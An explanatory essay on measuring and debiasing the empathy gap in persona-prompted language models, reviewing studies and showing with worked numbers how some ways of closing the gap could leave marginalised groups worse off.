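# Debiasing language models for underrepresented groups: how it can worsen power imbalances, and how to guard against that

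## What do bias, debiasing and the empathy gap mean?

Debiasing a language model means changing the model, or what goes into it, so that it treats social groups more equally. Developers can change the text the model learns from, its later training, its internal workings or the instructions it receives. Some researchers have warned that careless debiasing could leave less powerful groups worse off. Understanding their argument requires a few ideas from computer science and one from social psychology.

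### How a model picks up ideas about groups

The most familiar kind of language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit a large body of text. This text contains hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023). A model can pick up bias from the text without anyone writing in a rule about women or Muslims. If people tend to finish "The man was known for" differently from "The woman was known for", a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce the difference. Training can also amplify a bias beyond what the data contain, for instance when developers optimise for overall accuracy and ignore how it varies between groups.

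Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and used a second program to classify them as positive, neutral or negative. In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". The corresponding figures for human sentences from the web were 68% and 69%. After the researchers trained some smaller models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, those models' figures rose from 86% and 82% to 361% and 550%. When they removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts before training a small model, GPT-2, its bias returned to roughly its original level or fell below it. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak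 evidence about current chatbots, but the before-and-after comparison is still good evidence that a model's bias for "us" and against "them" depends on its training text.

Most chatbots then go through a second kind of training, on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, over many pairs. A separate program, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. This can reduce bias. Hu and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without training to follow instructions. They found less hostility to out-groups in the trained versions, but no significant drop in favouritism towards the in-group.

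It can also pass on, unevenly, the prejudices of the people who did the choosing. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models, five of them in depth. One test compares the scores a model gives to two continuations of a short context, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Leading reward models favoured the contradicting continuation for race and religion but the stereotyped one for gender and occupation. These tendencies nearly cancelled in the overall score, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the model almost neutral. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found that reward models fit the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's preferences did not solve the problem.

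### Described badly, served badly

Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results for them, that stems from long-standing imbalances of power built into society. By this definition, a difference in a model's output counts as bias only if it stems from those imbalances.

The harm can take two broad forms. The first, which researchers call representational harm, occurs when a model describes a group badly or leaves it out. For example, a model links Muslims with terrorism, or replies "I'm sorry to hear that" to the sentence "I'm an autistic dad", as though autism were a misfortune. Another example is the phrase "both genders", which leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

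In the second form, a model serves members of a group badly, whatever it writes about them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Quality-of-service harms occur when the system works less well for some users. For example, performance drops for speakers of non-standard dialects on tasks from translation to question answering. Allocational harms affect access to jobs, credit, housing or care, such as when a model used in hiring recommends less prestigious work to speakers of marginalised dialects.

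In their surveys, Gallegos and colleagues count poor performance as a representational harm, while Ziems and colleagues put it in a separate category. For debiasing, it matters whether a complaint is about what the model writes about people or how well it works for them, because fixing one problem may not fix the other. For example, a chatbot could stop repeating stereotypes about speakers of African American English but still misread their questions.

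Researchers often turn "unequal" into a number by means of group fairness. They choose some measure M, such as accuracy, and require that for any two groups G and G′

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference they will tolerate. Everything hangs on the choice of M, which Gallegos and colleagues call subjective and contextual. The condition has limits even when M is well chosen. A model can satisfy it for women and for Black people and still fail Black women, and it restricts only the distance between groups, not the level that either one receives. A stricter-sounding relative, invariance, asks for the same answer whichever group the question names. That is the ordinary idea of equal treatment applied to a chatbot.

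### Dominant, marginalised, underrepresented and minority groups

The terms "marginalised", "underrepresented" and "minority" have different meanings, though writers on bias often use them interchangeably. A marginalised group has less social, economic or political power than a dominant group in the setting under discussion. An underrepresented group appears less often in data, institutions or decisions than its share of the population would suggest. A minority is a group that is smaller in number.

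Being a minority, being underrepresented in training data and being marginalised do not always go together. Native English speakers from wealthy Western countries are a small minority of the world's people, but Ziems and colleagues report that the collection and filtering of training data tend to over-represent them, and few would call them marginalised. A Hindi-speaking judge in Delhi belongs to a group whose language is scarce in such data, but she holds considerable power where she lives. Power also depends on the setting, and the same judge might have much less of it as a new immigrant in Ohio.

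Gallegos and colleagues point out that labeling people by group can legitimize the boundaries between groups and reinforce the hierarchy behind them. But nobody can measure disparities between groups without such labels.

### Where developers intervene

Developers can act at five main points:

- In the training data, they can add copies of sentences with the groups swapped, so that "she is a surgeon" turns up as often as "he is a surgeon".
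- In further training, they can reward answers that human raters judge to be free of stereotypes.
- In the weights, they can alter a small set of numbers so that a stereotyped sentence and its opposite become equally likely.
- In the internal activity, they can subtract a pattern associated with gender or race while the model is working on an answer.
- In the prompt, they can add an instruction such as "Treat all genders equally."

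The first two require large amounts of data and a full training process. The other three work on a model that has already been trained, and *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) describes each in detail. Its example of weight editing is BiasEdit, which uses small auxiliary networks to learn what changes to make to the weights. These networks are trained to bring the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences closer together while keeping the model's other predictions steady, so that it does not lose its language ability.

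Altering internal activity is the least intuitive of the five. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, a vector, for every token. Chand and colleagues feed in contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", subtract one resulting vector from the other, and repeat this for many pairs. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the single direction along which these differences vary most. If v is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the model's vector at some later moment, the intervention replaces h with

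h′ = h − α(h · v)v.

The product h · v measures how far h points along the supposed gender direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Chand and colleagues use α = 1, which removes all of it. They apply the operation either to one layer near the end of the model or, more aggressively, to the last five layers.

The procedure assumes that a bias lies along one direction, which is doubtful. Chand and colleagues cite Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who found that biased concepts can stay clustered after that direction is removed. For similar reasons, Gallegos and colleagues use "debiased" only to mean that someone has applied a debiasing method, whether or not it worked, which is the safest way to read the word throughout this literature.

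### The empathy gap

In psychology, "empathy gap" is a looser term for what Cikara and three co-authors (2014) call "intergroup empathy bias", the difference between what people feel for strangers in their own group and for strangers outside it. In *Us and Them*, Cikara, Bruneau and Saxe (2011) describe empathy as a process in which people recognise an emotion in someone else, feel something that matches it, and want to relieve the other person's suffering, which often leads them to help. This process breaks down easily when the sufferer belongs to an out-group, meaning any group the observer is not part of.

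Some of the evidence that Cikara and colleagues review is physiological. In one experiment, Black and White participants watched a pin prick a hand while researchers recorded responses in the matching muscle of the participant's own hand. The muscle responded when the hand belonged to someone of the participant's own race or was coloured purple, but not when it belonged to someone of the other racial group. The response to the purple hand makes unfamiliarity a poor explanation for the gap. The gap can also arise without a history of conflict. Researchers randomly assigned children to a red or a blue team, and the children felt more for a rejected teammate than for a rejected child on the other team.

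People also tend to help a group less when they feel less empathy for it. After Hurricane Katrina struck the southern United States in 2005, people who attributed fewer distinctively human emotions, such as anguish or mourning, to victims of another race were less willing to volunteer for relief work. This fits the chain that Cikara and colleagues describe, but it is a correlation, and a third factor, such as general prejudice, could explain both.

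An empathy gap between two groups can come from too little empathy for outsiders or from extra empathy for one's own group, and an average difference does not show which. In a brain-imaging study that Cikara and colleagues discuss, Black and White Americans both showed matching responses to the pain of Black and White people, but only the Black participants showed additional activity, in a region of the prefrontal cortex, when the sufferer was Black. Cikara and colleagues thought minority status probably played a part, and they named differences in power as a subject for future research.

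The bias is common without being universal. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* *(Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals)*

 reports it between political groups as well, but *Culture, Sex, and Group-Bias in Trait and State Empathy* describes a study in which Chinese participants empathised more with another ethnic group's positive emotions than with their own group's. For negative emotions the same participants favoured their own group, and Australian participants did so for both.

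### Why the gap matters for chatbots

A language model has no group of its own, but it can be instructed to adopt an identity, called a persona. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) reports that models with personas mostly rated the feelings of the persona's own group as stronger than those of outsiders in the same situation. The researchers use these ratings as a stand-in for empathy, as some studies of people do, but do not believe that the models empathise with anyone.

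Such a rating could matter whenever a model helps one person write to another. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to draft a note to an employee whose father has died. If the model underrates the employee's grief because the manager and employee belong to different groups, the note may sound cold, and the employee will probably blame the manager. Hou and colleagues worry that prejudice could affect relationships in this way without either person noticing. This is plausible, but their experiment did not measure it, because they collected ratings and not messages.

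People also bring their distress to chatbots directly. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five adults under 30. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, which leaves few chances for someone else to notice a dismissive answer. The share looks much lower in England. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which it was nearly 3% among adolescents, but markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. If a model takes some groups' distress less seriously, the people it fails may be among those who use it most.

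Hou and colleagues warn that "addressing the empathy gap in communication without care could potentially exacerbate existing power imbalances." They are concerned with power more than with numbers, noting that people from underrepresented groups may already face discrimination from dominant ones.

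## How is the gap measured, and whom does it disadvantage?

Hou and colleagues measured the gap by giving a model the same short story many times, changing only who judged the feeling and who had it. They then condensed the answers into one score, δ. The score is good evidence that group membership affects a model's answers, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is or whom it disadvantages.

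### The rating task

Hou and colleagues took their 6,050 stories from crowd-enVENT, a collection in which people completed the sentence "I felt ... when ..." with something that had happened to them. The stories cover twelve emotions, including sadness, fear, shame, joy, pride and boredom.

Each prompt assigns one identity to the model, called the perceiver, and one to the person whose emotion it rates, called the experiencer. For example, a prompt might tell the model "You are a white person", say that an African American is describing a situation in which they felt sad, and then give the story. The model has to rate how much sadness that person felt, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely), and reply with only the number. The experiment ignores the real writer's identity, so it can attribute the same job rejection to a Hindu in one prompt and to a Christian in the next.

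The identities fall into three categories. Race or ethnicity includes 18 names for four US census groups (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic), because names for the same group, such as "a Caucasian" and "a European American", may carry different connotations. Nationality covers 21 countries, and religion covers Christians, Muslims, Jews, Buddhists and Hindus. Each category also includes an unspecified "a person" for reference. Within a category, every perceiver judged every experiencer.

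The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B, all released in 2024 with weights that anyone can download. The number before the B is the count of weights in billions. Since a model's answers can depend on wording, Hou and colleagues ran everything in seven prompt settings, a default and six variants that each changed one feature of it. Three variants told the model more forcefully to adopt the persona, for instance by requiring answers in "strict accordance with the nature of this identity". One shortened the scale to 0–10, and two rewrote the story, one as a complete first-person sentence and the other in the third person. Each model produced about 37 million ratings in total.

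### From ratings to δ

Take one model, one category and one prompt setting. For each perceiver p and experiencer e, average the ratings over all the events and call the result M⁰(p, e). These averages form a grid, with perceivers down the side and experiencers along the top. If μ is the mean of the grid and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the averages spread, then the standardised grid is

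M(p, e) = (M⁰(p, e) − μ) / σ,

and the empathy gap score is

δ = (mean of M over in-group pairs) − (mean of M over out-group pairs).

A pair is in-group when both identities belong to the same group, even under different names, such as "a Latina" and "a Latino American". The unspecified person counts as neither in-group nor out-group. A δ of 1 means that in-group ratings average one standard deviation higher than out-group ratings.

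A positive δ could arise by chance, for example if one persona rates everybody generously and a few high ratings happen to fall on in-group pairs. Hou and colleagues checked this with a permutation test. They shuffled the rows of the grid, separately shuffled the columns, and recalculated δ, 10,000 times. This keeps each persona's ratings together, so a generous persona stays generous, but randomizes which cells count as in-group. For race in Llama-3.1-8B, 95% of the shuffled scores fell between −0.23 and 0.22, while the real score was 1.73.

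The test is coarser for religion because five religions allow only 120 ways to match perceivers with experiencers. Llama-3.1-8B's real score, 1.97, still lies outside the range of its shuffled scores, −0.61 to 1.18. Mistral-7B's real score, 0.46 with the default prompt, falls within the range of its shuffled scores.

Averaged over all categories and settings, δ was 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B. The last figure is close to zero partly because opposite results cancelled out. Llama-3.1-70B averaged about 0.55 for race, 0.25 for nationality and −0.40 for religion, where a negative score means that personas rated the feelings of other religions' members as stronger than those of their own. Its religion score was negative in five of the seven settings, and in three of those it fell below the range that shuffling produced, with a low of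 −1.20.

Race gives the most consistent result. δ was positive and above the shuffled range in all 28 combinations of the four models and seven settings, which is solid evidence that these models respond to a racial match between perceiver and experiencer.

### The gap in rating points

Because δ is in standard deviations, it depends on how much a model's ratings vary in the first place. If a model gives almost everyone 80, a tiny preference for the in-group can produce a respectable δ. To get back to points on the 100-point scale, multiply δ by σ (the mean μ cancels out in the subtraction). For race in Llama-3.1-8B this gives 1.73 × 15.37, or about 27 points. The same calculation for every model, using the spreads that Hou and colleagues published for the default prompt, gives a very different picture from δ alone:

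| Model | δ for race | Spread σ for race | Gap for race, in points | Gap for nationality, in points | Gap for religion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 15.37 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 4.46 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 1.14 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 1.13 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The racial gap is large in practical terms only in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Its gap is three times that of Mistral-7B when measured by δ, but about forty times as large in points (27 versus 0.7). A 27-point difference could plausibly turn a warm message into a perfunctory one. Readers are very unlikely to notice a 0.7-point difference, even though averaging over thousands of stories makes it statistically clear.

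The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are probably somewhat too high. With one of the strict persona prompts, its published δ for nationality is 3.78, exactly the distance between the highest and lowest cells in the published grid. For that to be right, every in-group average would have to equal the maximum and every out-group average the minimum. More likely, Hou and colleagues standardised over slightly different sets of cells, perhaps leaving out the unspecified person when they calculated δ. That would change the conversion by some points, but not enough to bring this model close to the others.

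Wording also affects the gap in points more than it affects δ. When a third-person story replaced the default version, δ for race in Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 1.73 to 1.62, while the gap in points fell by half, from about 27 to 13. Two strict persona prompts instead widened the spread of the model's nationality ratings, by 50% and 59%, but they also led the model to refuse often. In the race category, refusals removed 43% of the events from the estimates under one strict prompt and 54% under the other. Many of the removed events involved a Black experiencer with a Caucasian or Latino persona.

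### Who gives less, and who receives less

A positive δ does not show who is worse off. Suppose personas A and B both rate their own group's feelings at 80. If each rates the other group at 60, the gap is 20 points and both groups lose equally. If A rates B at 40 while B rates A at 80, the gap is again 20 points, but only B loses. Only the individual ratings in the grid distinguish these cases.

In Hou and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the strongest gap, White personas gave the highest ratings overall and Black personas the lowest. Among experiencers, Asians received the lowest ratings and Hispanic people the highest, with "a Latina" at the top. These rankings are only suggestive because they come from the shading of a heat map, not a formal comparison of group averages. They also fit poorly with the paper's summary, which refers to lower intensities for minority groups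 overall, because Hispanic people are a minority in the United States.

Low numbers harm different people depending on where in the grid they occur. When a model underrates the feelings of Asian experiencers, Asian people may miss out on sympathy. When a Black persona gives everyone low ratings, the model portrays Black people as unfeeling, which is a representational harm. This could become a practical harm if an assistant wrote colder messages on behalf of Black users. Nothing in the human evidence suggests this portrayal is accurate. In the brain-imaging study that Cikara and colleagues describe, Black participants responded to the pain of both Black and White people.

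A group's relative power may explain the pattern, and Hou and colleagues ask whether it affects how a model predicts the group will empathise with others. They also suggest a more mundane explanation for the White personas, which is that models may treat an unspecified person as White by default, so "You are a white person" changes little. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unspecified person gives and receives high ratings. Results from one model and four census categories cannot distinguish between these explanations.

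The nationality grid is harder still to describe in terms of dominant and marginalised groups. The lowest rating came when a Palestinian persona judged an Israeli's feelings, and ratings dipped similarly when a Ukrainian persona judged a Russian's. Hou and colleagues think the model is probably reflecting the wars between these nations. They also compared the full set of ratings given by each country's persona, and found that personas from English-speaking and western European countries rated others much as each other did, and somewhat differently from personas from African and Islamic countries. Among religions, the Buddhist persona distinguished relatively little between groups, which may reflect Buddhism's association with compassion.

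In all these cases, the model seems to act out a popular idea of how such a person feels about others. An actual Palestinian or Buddhist might feel differently. The dip between Palestinian personas and Israeli experiencers would count toward δ in the same way as a White persona's indifference to a Black experiencer. But if a developer removed that dip, it would be odd to say they had corrected a dominant group's indifference to a weaker one.

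### When the identity belongs to the user

Chatbot users are more likely to reveal something about themselves than to tell the model to be White. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, giving an identity to the user but not to the model. They built 315 user personas from eight cultural regions, four genders and six age bands, any of which could be left out. They tested Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 emotional experiences from an older international survey.

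Each model first named the user's emotion in one word, and Malik and colleagues used a published dictionary to convert that word into intensities of eight basic emotions. In one case, a model chose "angry" for an English-speaking persona and "upset" for one from a Confucian culture, the survey researchers' label for a region that includes China and Japan. "Upset" scores lower on anger and higher on sadness. Each model then wrote a reply, which a program called EPITOME scored from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: emotional reaction (expressing warmth or concern), interpretation (showing an understanding of the situation) and exploration (asking about what the user has not yet mentioned).

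For any attribute a, such as "female", the effect is the average change in a score when a is added to the prompt:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a) − Y(s, ∅)],

where s is the story, Y the score, and ∅ a prompt with no persona. Malik and colleagues calculated this first with a as the only attribute, and then with a added to personas that already had other attributes.

Confucian personas did worst. When culture was the only attribute, their replies scored lower in all four models, by 0.10 to 0.56 points on the two-point scale for emotional reaction and by 0.23 to 0.84 for exploration. DeepSeek-V3, which has a Chinese developer, showed the largest drop in emotional reaction. The low scores for Confucian personas agree with the low ratings for Asian experiencers in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the two experiments used different models, stories and measures.

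Adding age and gender changed the size of the effect. The drop in exploration for Confucian personas shrank from 0.84 to 0.43 in GPT-4o mini and from 0.71 to 0.46 in DeepSeek-V3, but grew from 0.23 to 0.42 in Gemini. Some effects also changed sign. In Llama-3-70B, the label "female" raised the anger attributed to the user by 0.007 on its own but lowered it by 0.006 in combination with other attributes. The effect of "male" went from −0.005 to 0.003. These shifts are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, even given that most intensities in the dictionary are below 0.2, so they are weak evidence of a meaningful reversal. The larger changes for Confucian personas are still reason enough not to predict how a model will treat an old Japanese woman by adding up how it treats old people, Japanese people and women.

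The prompts may account for some of the differences. In the first task, they included an instruction to consider the user's background when interpreting emotions, so a model that ignored culture would have failed to follow it. The prompts also described users in terms that hardly anyone would choose, such as "a 0-17 age category, Protestant Europe culture and male gender". Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o mini often failed to repeat the description accurately when asked who the user was.

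*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tests a situation closer to ordinary use, in which a model has a stored profile of its user. Mistral Large V2 and Qwen3-4B scored lower on emotional understanding when the profile described a Muslim. Other effects had no consistent direction. On a separate test of managing emotions, profiles of non-binary users raised several models' scores but lowered the score of one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and profiles of Black users raised a DeepSeek model's score. A user's identity can therefore change how a model reasons about emotions, but which users this disadvantages depends on the model and the task.

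### What newer models do

The original experiment tested four models from 2024, and the 2026 studies examine parts of the question without repeating the full design.

The most reassuring result concerns pain. Bias in judging pain is well documented among human clinicians. In one study, half of the White medical trainees believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and these trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models short medical cases and asked them to rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decide on treatment. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied through a name such as Lakisha Washington. The models ranged from a version of Llama with three billion weights to Claude Haiku 4.5 and a very large open model released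 in October 2026.

In the broader of Young and Matthews's two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. They also tested whether they could rule out a difference of a given size. For pain ratings, they ruled out a difference larger than one point in every comparison. On cases written by clinicians, they ruled out a difference larger than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. A quarter of a point on this scale corresponds to 2.5 points out of 100, far below the gap in Llama-3.1-8B.

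However, the study always gave the model the role of "a physician", with no race specified. So the experiment tested whether Black patients' pain gets lower ratings in general, and could not detect a bias that appears only when rater and patient belong to different groups.

Racial personas still strongly affect recent models. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, told GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano to pretend to be people of a given age, race and gender, and to report how they felt about news headlines. In 82 of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White personas, the Black persona reported more negative feelings, such as anger, fear or confusion. The pattern held for headlines that had nothing to do with race. These results do not amount to an empathy gap, because the personas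 reported their own feelings rather than judging other people's. But they make it unlikely that newer models ignore the instruction to be Black or White.

Some of the newest models no longer favour their own group because of a label alone. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed 18 models in teams with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold and had them divide ten points between a teammate and an outsider. When the model had nothing to gain, the team label alone moved GPT-5.4's split by 9.2 points in the teammate's favour. When the model could keep points for itself, the effect fell to 4.4. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly in both versions. However, Astra did respond strongly to a scripted history in which the two groups had already favoured their own members.

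Chen's comparison raises a doubt about the original ratings, although Blue and Gold carry none of the history that race or religion does, and dividing points is different from empathizing. A model gives up nothing by assigning a rating, just as in the free version of the points game, and a prompt that mentions little besides two identities makes it likely to act out the relationship between them. The same model might show a much smaller gap on a real task, such as drafting a letter of condolence. Current models probably treat sufferers with different named identities much more equally than Llama-3.1-8B did, at least when the models aren't assigned an identity themselves. It is unclear whether they still do so with a racial or religious persona.

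### Is a rating a measure of empathy?

An intensity rating is an incomplete proxy for empathy because it captures only the recognition of what someone feels. A torturer may know exactly how much pain his victim is in. Someone who rates a stranger's grief 60 out of 100 might also do more to help than someone who rates it 95.

A high rating can also reflect a stereotype rather than empathy, even for the group that is rated highest in the grid. The score pools twelve emotions and treats more intensity as more empathy for all of them. That makes sense for sadness at a bereavement, but it is much less clear for anger, since a model that attributes more anger to Black people may just be repeating a stereotype. AlDahoul and colleagues treat the extra negative emotion that models assign to Black personas as bias, whereas similar numbers could be counted as sympathy in a rating experiment. Hou and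 colleagues themselves wonder whether the high ratings for "a Latina" reflect an old stereotype of women as excessively emotional.

Scoring written replies avoids some of this, but whether a persona appears to make a model less empathetic can depend on the scale used. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave personas to Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that showed the largest gap in ratings, and had it answer posts by people seeking support. They scored the replies on the same EPITOME scales as Malik and colleagues. Compared with a plain "person", a Black persona scored 0.11 lower on emotional reaction but 0.48 higher on interpretation. The pattern did not recur in two other models.

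The scales are unreliable. Ha and colleagues had both EPITOME and a GPT-5 mini judge score the same replies using the same written criteria. On interpretation, Llama's ordinary replies averaged 0.46 out of 2 with one and 1.88 with the other. The two agreed better on the direction of changes in emotional reaction and exploration than on absolute levels, so comparisons between groups may still hold. But a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between personas seems hard to trust when the instruments disagree by 1.4.

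A model told "You are a Black person" has no experience of being Black, and AlDahoul and colleagues warn against reading its output as the perspective of real people. The ratings show what the model associates with a label. They would matter to a Black user only if the model also picked up the user's identity in conversation and adopted it as its own point of view when judging other people, which none of these studies tested. The work on user profiles suggests that models do react to who the user is, though not in the uniform pattern that a simple in-group preference would predict.

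The hardest problem is that the rating experiment does not establish which ratings are correct. Hou and colleagues compare a model's ratings only with one another, not with how strongly the person who lived through the event felt. Malik and colleagues did compare models with human reports, and the models did badly. They matched the writer's own word for the emotion only 13% to 19% of the time, although this strict test marks near-synonyms as wrong. The differences they produced between cultures also matched poorly with an international poll. People in African and Islamic countries reported the most anger in the poll, but the models did not reproduce this pattern. The models also attributed especially low anger to Confucian personas, which contradicted the poll.

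Suppose a model rates a woman's grief at 70 if she is White and 45 if she is Asian, though the bereavement is the same. Unless her identity is evidence about how she felt, at least one rating must be wrong. But the true figure could be 70, 45 or 90, and a developer could close the gap by setting both ratings to any of those values.

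## Why might closing the gap harm the groups it is meant to help?

A developer who wants two ratings to match can raise the lower one, lower the higher one, or offset the difference by changing a third rating. Some ways of closing an empathy gap would leave a marginalised group worse off, so Hou and colleagues' warning is best read as a worry about which method the developer chooses.

### The argument and its missing steps

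Hou and colleagues warn only briefly, at the end of their paper, that careless correction could worsen power imbalances. They point to existing discrimination and say that an empathy gap is not always harmful, since preferring one's own group can help its members stay united and find resources and support. They do not explain how correction would worsen the imbalances. They also did not test whether it does, because they measured the gap without trying to reduce it.

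As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. If a group already faces discrimination, that looks like a reason to close the gap sooner. The argument needs some further premises, and a fuller version might run like this:

1. Preference for one's own group can benefit its members through cohesion and mutual support.
2. Members of marginalised groups may already face discrimination from dominant groups.
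3. They therefore depend more on support from their own group, and lose more if it weakens.
4. Some ways of closing the gap weaken that support, or demand more empathy from marginalised people, without improving how dominant groups treat them.
5. A developer who looks only at the size of the gap may choose one of those ways.
6. So closing the gap without care could worsen the imbalance.

Hou and colleagues state premises 1 and 2, and premises 3 to 5 are a reconstruction. Only research on human groups can settle whether marginalised people depend more on their own group. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that some ways of closing the gap are harmful. Whether developers would choose them is an empirical question, and some of the clearest evidence comes from older work on classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk".

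### Four ways to reach zero

In an invented example, a model has two personas, one from a dominant group D and one from a marginalised group M. Each persona rates the grief of people in both groups, and the example assumes that a higher rating is better for the grieving person. D→M is the average rating that persona D gives to the grief of people in M. The averages are 60 for D→D, 50 for D→M, 46 for M→D and 56 for M→M.

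The in-group ratings average 58 and the out-group ratings 48, so the raw gap is 10 points. The four ratings have a standard deviation of about 5.39, which gives δ = 10 / 5.39 ≈ 1.86. That is close to the real score for race in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.73. Here are four changes that each bring the gap to zero:

| Change | D→D | D→M | M→D | M→M | Average received by D | Average received by M | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
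| None | 60 | 50 | 46 | 56 | 53 | 53 | 10 |
| Raise both out-group ratings by 10 | 60 | 60 | 56 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Lower both in-group ratings by 10 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 46 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Raise only M→D, to 66 | 60 | 50 | 66 | 56 | 63 | 53 | 0 |
| Lower only M→M, to 36 | 60 | 50 | 46 | 36 | 53 | 43 | 0 |

Raising both out-group ratings helps both groups. If both in-group ratings are lowered instead, each group loses five points on average. If only M→D rises, the dominant group gains ten points and the marginalised group gains nothing. If only M→M falls, the dominant group is unaffected and the marginalised group loses ten points, all from its own side's ratings.

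δ is zero in all four cases. The reason is that the gap is an average of two preferences:

gap = ½ [(D→D − D→M) + (M→M − M→D)].

The first bracket measures how much persona D favours its own group, and the second measures how much persona M favours its own. Both start at 10. Either raising M→D to 66 or lowering M→M to 36 changes the second bracket to −10, which cancels the unchanged 10 in the first. The score is then zero, although both personas favour the dominant group by ten points.

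Standardising the ratings also hides whether the developer raised both out-group ratings by ten points or lowered both in-group ratings by ten. Either way, persona D's standardised ratings are one standard deviation above the mean and persona M's are one below. A reader would need the original mean to tell which change was made, since it is 58 in the first case and 48 in the second. Someone who saw only δ couldn't check this, but Hou and colleagues publish means and spreads for Llama-3.1-8B, so a careful reader of their paper could.

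δ can even improve while the gap stays open. Suppose persona M simply becomes colder and rates everyone 20 points lower, so that M→D is 26 and M→M is 36. The gap is still 10, but the spread has grown to 13, and δ falls to 0.77. Now suppose instead that persona D stops marking down the marginalised group, so that D→M rises to 60 and nothing else changes. Many people would want this repair first. It halves the gap, but δ falls only to 0.87. A developer who ranked the two changes by δ would prefer the one that makes marginalised people look unfeeling.

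### Who ends up doing the changing?

Real corrections need not take the harmful routes, but Hou and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B give one reason to think that some might. White personas marked down outsiders less than other personas did, so much of the gap comes from how Black, Asian and Hispanic personas rate others. A method that reduced the largest discrepancies first would mostly change those ratings, and would do less about how White personas rate everyone else. The result would be milder than in the invented example, because some of the outsiders who gained would themselves be marginalised, such as Asian people rated by a Black persona.

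Suppose a Black tenant asks an assistant to draft a complaint to a White landlord about a broken boiler. After the correction, the draft might dwell on how stressful it must be to manage a building, while the landlord's assistant answers as coolly as before, though nobody has shown that this happens.

Applying the same correction to every persona can still have unequal effects. Ha and colleagues found a direction for emotional reaction in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing its internal activity on high-scoring and low-scoring replies, then added it while the model wrote. On the two-point scale, the White persona's score for emotional reaction rose from 1.11 to 1.28 and the Black persona's from 1.03 to 1.08, widening the difference from 0.08 to 0.20. When the researchers subtracted the same quantity instead, the difference shrank to 0.05, but both scores fell, so the replies were most equal when they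 showed the least emotional reaction.

These changes are small and come from a single run of one model on 200 posts per persona, so some of them are probably noise. A second result makes the pattern more plausible. Across three models, only about 3% of the internal change caused by a persona lay along the directions that Ha and colleagues had found for empathy, so turning empathy up may do little to remove whatever the persona adds. Ha and colleagues advise against using a single such direction for debiasing.

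Lowering M→M, the other one-sided change in the invented example, corresponds to a loss of solidarity. A developer might cause it by training a model to give the same answer whichever groups are involved, which treats any extra warmth between people with a shared background as an error. For example, a refugee might ask an assistant for help writing to another refugee from the same war after a death. A good letter might mention what they both lived through, but a model that had learned to ignore the connection would leave it out.

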